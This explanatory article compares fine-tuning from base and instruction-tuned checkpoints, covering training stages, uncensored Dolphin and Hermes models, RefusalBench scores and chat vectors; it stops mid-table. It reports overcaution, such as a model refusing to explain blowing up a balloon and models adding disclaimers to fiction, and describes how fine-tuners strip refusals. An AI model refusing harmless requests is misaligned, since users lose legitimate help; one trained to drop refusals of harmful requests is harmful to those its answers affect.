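# Fine-tuning from base or instruction-tuned checkpoints: which values a model inherits

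## What is the difference between a base checkpoint and an instruction-tuned one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data, usually to make it behave in a way its developer did not provide for. The developer is the organisation that trained the model from scratch. Most people who fine-tune start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers often publish two versions of the same model. The base checkpoint contains the weights from before the developer trained the model to act as an assistant. The instruct release contains the weights from after that training, and it answers questions, refuses some requests and goes by a name. A fine-tuner (anyone other than the developer who trains the weights further) has to start from one of the two, and the resulting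 model may inherit some tendencies from the developer's training.

### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps, each meant to improve a numerical objective. The stages of training use different data, and later stages also use different objectives.

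Few developers document every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from crawled sources, including academic papers. The model is trained to predict each next token, with a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is zero when the model was certain and correct, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. It does not depend on whether the text gives good or bad advice, so each token of a forum insult counts the same as a token from an encyclopedia.

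Mid-training keeps this objective and changes the data. The developer lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and uses a smaller, more selective mix. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and the team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle. The weights at this point are the base checkpoint. Mid-training can improve a model a lot for the amount of data it uses. *How2Everything* (2026) tested models on writing how-to procedures, and the 7-billion-weight version of the earlier OLMo 2 scored 10.4 after pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training.

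Post-training covers everything the developer does from there on to shape behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which the developer collects prompts together with the answers the model should give. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

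where π stands for the probability the model assigns. This is the pretraining penalty again. The difference, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is that the developer leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users will ask. If some of the answers are polite refusals, the model learns those in the same way that it learns to write recipes.

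Preference optimisation needs two answers to each prompt and a verdict on which is better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write r(y) for π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage; r(y) is then the factor by which an answer has become more or less probable since. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻)])

in which y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, β a positive constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, traces DPO to an older recipe, in which the developer trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then optimises the language model against its scores.

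The verdicts can also come from a fixed rule instead of human judges. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which runs the main public repository of open-weight models, built preference data for its own small model, SmolLM3. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion weights and one with 0.6 billion, answered each prompt, and Hugging Face always counted the larger model's answer as the better one. SmolLM3 therefore learned to favour whatever distinguished the larger model's answers from the smaller one's.

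In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from checking the final result in mathematics or running tests on code. Ettinger and colleagues also applied the method to general chat, where no such check exists.

Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. In the rerun of OLMo 2's later stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), SFT started from the endpoint of mid-training, preference optimisation from the SFT model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning from the preference-optimised model. A developer can therefore publish a checkpoint after every stage. The Allen Institute does this for Olmo 3 and also publishes checkpoints from the middle of stages. Some of its OLMo 2 files also contain the optimizer state, the running averages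 that the training software keeps for every weight, which lets others resume pretraining where it stopped. Other developers publish much less. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no public base checkpoint. Post-training takes less time than the earlier stages. It took about 9 of the 56 days that the institute needed for its first 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

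### The same prompt before and after post-training

Lambert illustrates the change with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base checkpoint from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush and then went on to John McCain, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009, among other topics. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute post-trained from the same Llama weights, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model's most probable continuation is more of the sort of web page on which such a sentence might appear, and post-training makes a short reply the most probable continuation instead.

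Early base models might respond to a question with more questions like it, as if continuing a page of exercises, according to Aalto University's *Instruction tuning and RLHF*. Users can still get answers from a base checkpoint by writing a few sample questions with their answers, then adding the real question and leaving its answer blank. The pattern makes an answer the likely continuation.

With an instruct release, the chat template does this job. It is a short piece of code, supplied with the model, that turns a conversation into the single stream of tokens the model can process. It gives every message a role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the application, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. In Lambert's example, the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in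 one sitting. The template writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the instruction and a marker that closes the turn. It formats the user's question the same way, then opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty. The model continues from there until it produces the closing marker. Developers put their post-training examples through the template, so the markers become a strong cue for assistant behaviour. A base checkpoint's training data may have contained few or none of these markers.

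The template can also add text. When the user supplies no system message, SmolLM3's template inserts one stating that the model is a helpful assistant named SmolLM and that Hugging Face trained it. During development, a bug replaced the custom system messages in every training example with this default, and the model then ignored instructions to speak as a pirate. Benchmark scores had not revealed the bug, and Hugging Face reports that fixing it did not change them. Anyone comparing two checkpoints therefore has to control the template and the system message, or they may attribute to the weights behavior that the prompt caused.

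### Dispositions, refusals and personas

Fine-tuners often speak of a model's "values". Here the word means things that anyone can count in the model's output, and it does not imply that a model values things as a person does.

A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model does, such as how often it declines a certain class of request, which side it takes on a disputed policy, or how it describes itself. Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. One answer is therefore weak evidence of a disposition, and it is better to measure a rate over many prompts and repeated runs.

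A refusal is a single answer that declines to do what the user asked. The refusal rate over a defined set of prompts measures a model's disposition to refuse. Base checkpoints also refuse some requests, but their refusals are harder to count because they can produce rambling continuations that neither comply nor decline. If a study sorts every answer into "refused" or "complied", the base checkpoint's score depends on which label these continuations get.

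A persona is the character a model speaks as by default, including its name, tone and account of what it is. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes chat training as teaching a base model to adopt the persona of a helpful assistant. The Hermes 3 models, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, were very sensitive to the system message, and the largest did not necessarily speak as that assistant when the message was empty. A persona, like a refusal rate, is therefore a tendency that depends on the conditions, and a report of one should include the system message.

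### Inheritance in terms of weights

Let B stand for the base weights, a list of billions of numbers. The instruct release is B + D, where D is the list of changes that the developer's post-training made, one for each weight. Anyone who has both files can compute D by subtraction. Fine-tuning adds a further change, d, so the finished model is B + d if the fine-tuner started from the base checkpoint and B + D + d if they started from the instruct release. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer resources because it freezes the starting weights and trains only some small extra matrices, and it lets the fine-tuner keep d in a separate file. Even with identical data and settings, d will differ between the two starting points because every training step depends on the weights it acts on.

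The effect of D on behaviour can disappear even though D always remains a term in the sum B + D + d. Outputs do not add up the way weights do, so a small d may undo a tendency that came from D while barely changing most of the weights. "Inheritance" means the part of D's effect on behaviour that d leaves in place. It has to be assessed separately for each disposition, because a fine-tuned model might keep the writing style the developer trained into it but lose the refusals.

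Suppose a base checkpoint refuses 50% of some class of requests and its instruct release refuses 90%. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, so it helps to convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 0 for the base checkpoint and about 2.2 for the instruct release. Suppose also that fine-tuning both on the same data lowers each one's log-odds by 1.5.

| Starting checkpoint (invented figures) | Refusal rate before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Refusal rate after |
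|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 50% | 0 | −1.5 | about 18% |
| Instruct release | 90% | 2.2 | 0.7 | about 67% |

The gap is still 2.2 after fine-tuning, so on this scale the second model has inherited all of D's effect on refusals, although it refuses far less than the instruct release did. In percentage points, however, the gap widens from 40 to about 49. The fine-tuner would need a shift of −3.7 to bring the instruct release down to 18% as well.

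Real fine-tuning may shift the two checkpoints by different amounts, and the SFT loss is one reason. Suppose the training examples comply with the requests, and treat compliance as a yes-or-no choice. The loss is then −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of refusing is p. That slope starts at 0.9 for the instruct release and only 0.5 for the base checkpoint, which tends to close the gap. Data that contain nothing like these requests don't directly train the model to comply with them, and their effect on either refusal rate is much harder to predict.

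### Two meanings of "base model"

On Hugging Face's website, "base model" can also mean the model that another was made from, even if that model is already instruction-tuned. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* tells uploaders to fill in a "base_model" field if their model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a quantized (lower-precision) copy. The example in the documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that Lambert lists among those he helped build with DPO. In Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, the same field appears beside the plainer label "Finetuned From Model".

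Fine-tuners use "base" just as loosely. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as "base" in its results table, meaning the model before Nous Research trained it. The same row records that the model ran with thinking off. A switch between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning comes from post-training, so this "base" was an instruct release. File names are not a reliable guide either, since nothing in the names shows that Olmo-3-1025-7B is a base checkpoint and Qwen3.8-27B is an instruct one.

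Even among weights that precede assistant training, writers differ on which count as a base model. Ettinger and colleagues include mid-training in building the base model, while Lambert puts it under post-training. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* calls the label "very messy" because models now train on instruction and reasoning data during mid-training. The base checkpoint that developers publish normally comes after mid-training.

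## Why do some fine-tuners start from the base checkpoint?

Fine-tuners who start from a base checkpoint usually want to avoid the effects of the developer's post-training. Some object to the refusals and political leanings that may come with it, and others want an assistant whose behaviour follows from their own data. Researchers may want to keep the developer's post-training from affecting an experiment. All of them have to teach the model to hold a conversation, which takes more work than adjusting a model that already can.

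### Hartford's four reasons

Eric Hartford, who founded the group behind the Dolphin series of open-weight chat models, gave four reasons in *Uncensored Models* for making chat models that do not refuse. When he wrote the post, many open chat models were made by training a base checkpoint, such as Meta's LLaMA, on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The new models learned ChatGPT's refusals and, in Hartford's view, a liberal American outlook. The values he objected to had therefore come from the fine-tuning data, so the base checkpoint was the place to start again.

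Hartford's argument is about people who run a model themselves. For public chatbots, he accepts alignment, by which he means training that gives a model rules or values. He thinks these chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or drugs, and he notes that alignment gives their operators legal and political protection.

He first argues that American popular culture is only one among many, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Tests of commercial models give this complaint some support. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join protests. Even when answering a user in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom than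 in countries that penalise such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. But when the Board asked for opinions about the same kinds of governments and leaders, it found no significant difference in refusal rates, according to its *An Export We Don’t Want*.

These results do not show which stage of training was responsible. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that ranks models on free expression, thinks companies' design choices are decisive, because the training data probably do not differ much between models. If that is right, a fine-tuner could avoid much of the tilt by starting from a base checkpoint. But the think tank inferred this from finished products, and a direct test would compare each product with its own base checkpoint. It also found that outright refusals had become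 rare, so a fine-tuner worried about politics would need to look at how a model argues as well as whether it answers.

Hartford also complains that alignment gets in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need a character who tortures and murders, some adults want erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about how a bomb works without intending to build one. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, observed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently added disclaimers when responding to plainly fictional prompts, while their own Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. They drew this from selected examples and did not measure rates. Refusals do hinder such users, but starting from a base checkpoint avoids them only if the new training data do not teach the same habit. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, fine-tuned a Llama base checkpoint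 on a small set of safety examples, and the resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Hartford argues from ownership that a model on his own computer should answer him, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. This supports a right to change the weights of any checkpoint, base or instruct. The argument leaves out other people whom the answers might harm, though Hartford holds the user responsible, as with a knife or a car. His group made a similar argument to businesses on the page for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. The group complained that the companies behind closed models control the system prompt, change or retire versions without warning, can see customers' queries and impose one alignment on every application. A business can avoid the first three problems by running any open-weight model on its own servers, including an instruct release.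 Only the complaint about alignment is relevant to the choice of starting checkpoint.

Hartford's fourth reason, "composable alignment", is about which model to start from. He thinks different groups should be able to add their own values to a model, and that this requires starting with a model that has none: "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of." By "base" he means an instruct model that follows instructions but has not learned to refuse. Such a model can be made by fine-tuning a base checkpoint.

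A reader who commented on the post wrote that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer and whether he would just give the model his own bias in another direction. This objection seems right for political content, because someone has to decide which answers about taxes or abortion count as biased, and the model learns from whatever answers remain.

 

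The objection has less force against refusals, because anyone can count those.

Hartford later acknowledged that a base checkpoint has a bias and beliefs that he cannot undo. Nous Research trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an instruct release, towards "Western values" and cut the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account from 22% to 0.9%. At least that kind of change therefore doesn't require an unaligned model. Starting from one might still make added values take hold more fully or more predictably, but Hartford offered no test of this.

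### Hartford's attempt with an instruct release

Hartford once tried starting from an instruct release instead. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that a Dolphin model made from Mistral 7B, a small model from Mistral AI, had refused a request about making an illegal drug. The user had found that Mistral's instruct release refused such requests but its base checkpoint did not, and asked which one Hartford had used. Hartford replied that he had tried the instruct release, "didn't like how it turned out" and retrained from the base checkpoint.

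Hartford did not say what he disliked, so the remark is weak evidence about what a model inherits from an instruct release. The complaint is more informative, because this Dolphin model refused even though it came from a base checkpoint. By "uncensored", Hartford meant only that the instruction data contained no refusals. He was unwilling to train a model on examples of unethical answers. Refusals can also return if the training data includes answers that another model generated.

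### Nous Research and "neutral alignment"

Nous Research fine-tunes other developers' models and calls its Hermes series "neutrally aligned". In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues write that their training data strongly encourage the model to follow the system message and the user's instructions exactly, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. They argue that a language model has very little ability to act by itself and that this ability comes from the applications people build. They therefore want guardrails in those applications, because putting them in the model can close off lines of thinking in advance.

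A practical argument for leaving guardrails to the application is that its operator may know whether the users are toxicologists or schoolchildren, while the model has only the text it is given. But a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home may have no such application, and any guardrails are then the ones that person chooses to add.

Neutrality towards the user is also a value. Suppose a user asks for a message that will frighten a former partner. The model has to put either the user's wishes or the partner's interests first, so it can't be neutral between the two people. Hermes can be neutral in a narrower sense, by cooperating equally with a socialist and a libertarian. Some of Nous Research's other descriptions fit this behaviour better than "neutral" does. The company also used the term "user-aligned" in its launch announcement for Hermes 4, and it describes *Hermes 4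 14B* on the model's page as "aligned to you".

It is not always clear who "you" are. Cognitive Computations promises control of Dolphin 3.0 to the "system owner", who writes the system message and may want to restrict what users can do. The Hermes 3 team wants its model to follow both the system message and the user, but that does not settle which one it should follow when they conflict.

A model built to defer in this way should change a lot with its prompt, and Hermes 4 does. Teknium and colleagues changed the template's label for the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system message. The model then often took on a more peer-like, first-person persona and gave fewer disclaimers about itself. The other models they tried responded differently.

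### Which Dolphin and Hermes models began from base checkpoints?

Starting from a base checkpoint suits the aims of both series, but their makers did not always do so, and the documentation does not always make the starting checkpoint clear.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Was it a base checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, the Mistral 7B version in the discussion | Mistral 7B | Yes, according to Hartford |
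| Dolphin 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
| Dolphin X1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No |
| Hermes 3 8B, 70B and 405B | Llama 3.1 in the same sizes | Very probably |
| Hermes 4 70B and 405B | Llama 3.1 in the same sizes | Probably |
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B Base | Yes |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | Seed-OSS-36B-Base | Yes |

The Hermes 3 report calls the Llama 3.1 models its "base models". The term is sometimes used loosely, but the report defines a base model as one without instruction tuning, and its results table lists Meta's chat versions separately as "Llama 3.1 Instruct". For the two larger Hermes 4 models, Teknium and colleagues write only that they started from "versions of Llama 3.1", as they had for Hermes 3.

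Dolphin X1 is the clear exception. The hosting company Featherless AI lists it as an "uncensored" fine-tune of Meta's instruct release (*Dolphin X1 8B*, 2025). It comes from dphn, a separate Hugging Face account to which Hartford's group, now called Quixi AI, refers visitors who want Dolphin. Its makers evidently did not think they needed to start from a base checkpoint to remove a developer's refusals.

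### RefusalBench

Nous Research supports its claims about Hermes with its own test, RefusalBench. For the Hermes 4 report, Teknium and colleagues identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal, and the published scores are averages over five runs. A model scores by complying in 29 of the categories and by refusing in the other three, which are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

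| Model | Score with reasoning, or only score | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 | |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.23 | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.13 | |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | |
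| GPT-4o mini | 16.76 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.38 | |
| Cogito 70B | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.60 | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.79 | |

The three reversed categories show that even Nous Research thinks a model should refuse some requests. They also make the scores harder to interpret. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9 and a model that refused nothing about 91. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored below 9. Either the reversed categories contain fewer prompts than average, or the judge did not count all of the models' answers there as refusals. For example, it might not count a reply that offers a suicidal person a helpline.

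The scores show that Hermes 4 complies with many more of these requests than most of its competitors. But the largest version scored 57.1 at best, which is too low to support the description in VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* of a model designed to respond to "nearly any request".

Hermes 4 405B is more fairly compared with Llama 3.1 405B when its reasoning mode is off, because Llama 3.1 has no such mode. With reasoning off, Hermes 4 405B scores 43.2 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 21.7. Turning reasoning on raised Hermes 4 14B's score by 34 points with no change to the weights, so a gap measured with it on may partly reflect the reasoning mode rather than the choice to start from the base checkpoint.

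Even this gap of about 21 points does not isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint. Assuming that Hermes began from the base weights B and that the Llama score belongs to Meta's instruct release, the comparison is between B + d and B + D. The two models differ in all of their post-training, including the roughly 5 million examples that Nous Research used for Hermes 4. To measure that effect, someone would have to train Meta's instruct release on the same examples and compare the result with Hermes. The comparison between Hermes 4 14B and Qwen3 14B has the same flaw, although the report confirms that Hermes 4 14B started from a base checkpoint.

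*Cogito v1 Preview* reports that Deep Cogito started its first series of models, with up to 70 billion weights, from Llama and Qwen base checkpoints. Cogito 405B belongs to a later series, but if the company followed the same practice there, Deep Cogito's models started from base checkpoints and still have some of the lower scores in the table. Starting from a base checkpoint does not guarantee a model that rarely refuses.

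The test also favours Hermes by design. Nous Research chose categories that leading models tend to refuse, so those models were likely to score low, and a broader sample of everyday requests could produce much smaller gaps. The test has only 166 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone could move a score near 50 by up to about 8 points in either direction, while Hermes 4 405B led Grok 4 by less than 6 points. Repeated runs on the same prompts do not remove that uncertainty. Nous Research did publish the models' answers, so others can grade them again.

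Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this later model outscored all popular open and closed models on RefusalBench. It presents the result as a measure of being "helpful and aligned to the user's values", but the benchmark's judge records only whether the model refused, not whether its answer suited those values. Hermes 4.3 is confirmed to have started from a base checkpoint, but the announcement includes no version trained from Seed-OSS's instruct release, so this result also doesn't show what effect the starting checkpoint had.

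### Experimental control

Researchers may start from base checkpoints to see the effect of their own data directly, whatever their view of refusals. Kim and Kim, who studied which part of a safety example teaches a model to refuse harmless requests, used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B to minimise confounding from earlier instruction tuning.

Kim and Kim trained each model on 1,024 general instructions with answers and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and varied the form of the safety answers. In one version, each safety answer opened with a stock refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help, then explained the danger. Another version kept only the explanation. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the judge.

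| Llama 3.1 8B after training on | Complied with harmless requests (XSTest-Safe) | Complied with harmless requests (OKTest) | Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench) | Complied with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Dropping the stock refusal made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions, but it also slightly raised compliance on one of the two harmful sets. The other three base checkpoints showed the same trend. Even a friendly opening had an effect. Compliance on XSTest-Safe was only 44% when every safety answer began with "Thank you for asking!" before the explanation.

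Kim and Kim could also have made a fair comparison by starting every version from the same instruct release. But the model would already have had its developer's refusals, so the results would have mixed the effect of the new examples with how much of the earlier behavior persisted. Starting from a base checkpoint reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since mid-training data may already contain instructions and answers. It also means the findings apply most directly to models built from a base checkpoint. Adding the same 256 examples to an instruct release may have a smaller or different effect.

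## Why do others start from the instruct release?

An instruct release already does most of what people want from an assistant. It follows instructions and stops at the end of its turn, and recent releases can also call outside tools and reason before answering. It also has the developer's safety training, which some fine-tuners want to keep. Someone who starts there only has to train the changes they want, which can take far less data than building an assistant from a base checkpoint.

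### What a base checkpoint lacks

In *The Base Model Problem Nobody Warns You About*, Teeple describes replacing the instruct model behind a personal AI system called ANIMA with a base checkpoint that had no post-training. The instruct model often ended its replies with a question, and four rounds of prompt changes had only reduced this from seven replies in ten to two in ten. The base checkpoint didn't have this habit, but ANIMA broke within hours of the swap.

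The model kept producing variations on a sentence about being a machine that sometimes feels like more. When Teeple greeted it, it copied an example web search from its system prompt, so the software ran the search and Teeple got population statistics for Switzerland. A later reply ran on into the start of an invented next turn. When Teeple asked the model about itself, it gave a stock denial of being alive instead of following the system prompt's description of ANIMA.

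Teeple went back to the instruct model after a day. Some repairs had been quick to make, such as adding a penalty on repeated words and a list of strings at which the software cuts off the answer. The system prompt was harder to fix, because a base checkpoint tends to continue examples instead of treating them as instructions. This is one person's account of one system, and ANIMA's prompt had been written for an instruct model. The account shows how much the system had relied on the instruct release's training, but not how much fine-tuning would be needed to replace it.

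Fine-tuning can teach a base checkpoint all of these things, but only if the data cover them. Hermes 4 14B, which Nous Research trained from a Qwen3 base checkpoint, had trouble stopping even after extensive training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it was still reasoning when it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens 60% of the time. Its training examples were at most about 16,000 tokens long, so they had not taught it to end much longer reasoning. Teknium and colleagues then fine-tuned the model again, teaching it only to close its reasoning after 30,000 tokens. The share of unfinished answers fell to 0.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. The two larger Hermes 4 models did not need this fix, so starting from a base checkpoint was not the whole cause.

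Teaching a model to reason and use tools also takes a lot of preparation. The Hermes 4 data contain 3.5 million examples with reasoning and 1.6 million without. To collect correct reasoning, the team had models attempt tasks repeatedly and kept the attempts that passed one of about a thousand automatic checkers. The checker for tool use, for example, accepted an attempt only if its tool calls matched the reference calls exactly. A fine-tuner who starts from an instruct release with these abilities can skip this work, as long as the new training does not damage them.

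### The cost in tokens

The difference in scale is easiest to see in the number of tokens used for post-training.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Tokens used in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | Llama 3.1, very probably base | 390 million in the dataset |
| Hermes 4 | Llama 3.1, probably base, and Qwen3 14B Base | 19 billion in the dataset, 56 billion counting repeats |
| Trinity-Large-Preview | Trinity-Large-Base | 20 billion |
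| SmolLM3 | Its developer's own base checkpoint | 37.5 billion in the dataset |
| Olmo 3 family | Its developer's own base checkpoints | 45 billion |
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, an instruct release | 26.4 million in the dataset, 52.8 million counting repeats |

The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 figures come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* describes the model of that name as "lightly post-trained", although its post-training used 20 billion tokens. Arete is Nous Research's attempt to give a Chinese model Western values. Razzaq's *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026) gives a total of 52.8 million training tokens, and *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, says the model saw about 26.4 million tokens twice. This total is roughly a thousandth of what each Hermes 4 model processed.

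At the price Thinking Machines charges to train Qwen3.8-27B on its Tinker service, 52.8 million tokens would cost about $217, and 56 billion would cost about $230,000. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists the rate as $4.103 per million training tokens. Tinker manages the hardware while customers write the training code, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. These sums only illustrate the scale, because Tinker trains small LoRA adapters, while Nous Research changed all of Arete's language-model weights. Tinker charges the same for Qwen3.5-9B as for its base checkpoint, so the starting checkpoint affects the bill mainly by changing how many tokens the training needs.

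Individuals can run the smaller fine-tuning jobs. In *qwen38-et adapters*, pertlomp describes adapting Qwen3.8-27B to Estonian on a single consumer graphics card. The best version was trained on 131 million tokens of edited Estonian prose, with some further training on particular skills. By contrast, the largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 GPU-hours to train, or a little over two weeks on the team's 192 GPUs.

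The two projects had different goals, however, so the thousand-to-one ratio does not show how much more training a base checkpoint needs. Nous Research wanted Arete to answer political questions differently but otherwise behave like the model it started from, while Hermes 4 had to become a complete assistant, with and without reasoning. A full count for Arete would also include the post-training that Alibaba had already done. A fair comparison would require training both checkpoints until they were equally good at the same tasks and then counting the tokens.

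Building an assistant from a base checkpoint can also take much less data than Hermes 4 used. The Hermes 3 dataset was about a fiftieth of the size, and only 270 million of its 390 million tokens were answers that the model learned to produce. Much of the growth comes from Hermes 4's reasoning examples, which are on average five times as long as the others. Kim and Kim used only 1,280 examples to get base checkpoints to answer or refuse requests, which was enough for their experiment but would not make a competitive product.

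### What practitioners advise

Hugging Face advises teams considering pretraining their own model to first spend a few days building on an existing one, such as Qwen3 or Gemma 3. It recommends pretraining only if prompting, tools and post-training all fall short. It does not specify whether to build on the base or the instruct release.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?*, someone who wanted to classify texts asked which version of Llama 3.1 8B to fine-tune. A user named Sahar recommended the instruct version for most people, except those who need to adapt a model to a specialised field or want "significant differences in alignment". Sahar also suggested writing a test set, prompting several models and fine-tuning whichever did best. A base checkpoint would rarely do best, because it responds poorly to plain prompts.

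Tinker gives similar advice. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* recommended base checkpoints only for research or for customers running the full post-training process themselves. For a particular task or field, it recommended a post-trained model. That list had 22 models, including seven base checkpoints that Thinking Machines retired in June 2026. The later list has 26 models, two of them base checkpoints. It still recommends base checkpoints for research and post-training, but suggests starting task-specific work from a "hybrid" model, an instruct release that can answer with or without reasoning.

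*What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, a guide from the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, bases the choice on the amount of data. It generally recommends the base checkpoint for more than 1,000 examples, either version for 300 to 1,000 good ones, and the instruct release for fewer. It also recommends starting with instruct models, because they already work with chat templates and need less data, and encourages people to try both if they can.

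Unsloth's threshold is far lower than Tinker's advice implies, since few people would call 1,000 examples a full post-training process. The two are compatible if the finished model has only one job. A thousand labelled complaints might teach a base checkpoint to sort complaints, and that model would not need to hold a conversation. For a general assistant, the variety of the examples matters as well as their number.

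A more basic disagreement appears in the Hugging Face discussion *Why an instruct model may not be ideal for further fine-tuning?*, which LucienShui started by asking for evidence. The person who replied compared three procedures: training a base checkpoint on the new data alone, on general instructions and the new data together, or on the instructions first and the new data afterwards. Starting from an instruct release amounts to the third. They expected one of the first two to work best and valued the base checkpoint because it leaves all three open, but had no reference to offer. LucienShui had assumed that needing less data would also mean needing less computing, which is a good reason to accept the less flexible option.

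This advice isn't evidence of what most fine-tuners do. Hugging Face's model pages show a family tree built from the "base_model" field, so researchers can count the models that descend from a given checkpoint. The field can list either a base or an instruction-tuned checkpoint, so they would have to classify each parent. They would also have to follow chains of fine-tunes back to their origin and allow for uploaders who left the field blank.

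### Chat vectors

Some fine-tuners use both checkpoints. They train the base checkpoint on their own data and then add the weight changes from the developer's post-training. In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues did this to make chat models for languages other than English. They wanted to keep the safety training of Llama 2's chat version, because repeating it in another language would have required new human judgements and a difficult round of reinforcement learning.

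Their chat vector is the D defined earlier, the instruct weights minus the base weights. They trained the base checkpoint B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, which changed its weights by some amount c, and then added D, so the finished model was B + c + D. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the model on about 80,000 Chinese questions with answers written by GPT-4 before adding D.

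The table compares four ways of making a Chinese chat model from Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 gave each answer to 80 general questions a score out of 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers to 200 prompts in each safety category were unsafe.

| Procedure | General score | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, discrimination | Unsafe answers, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
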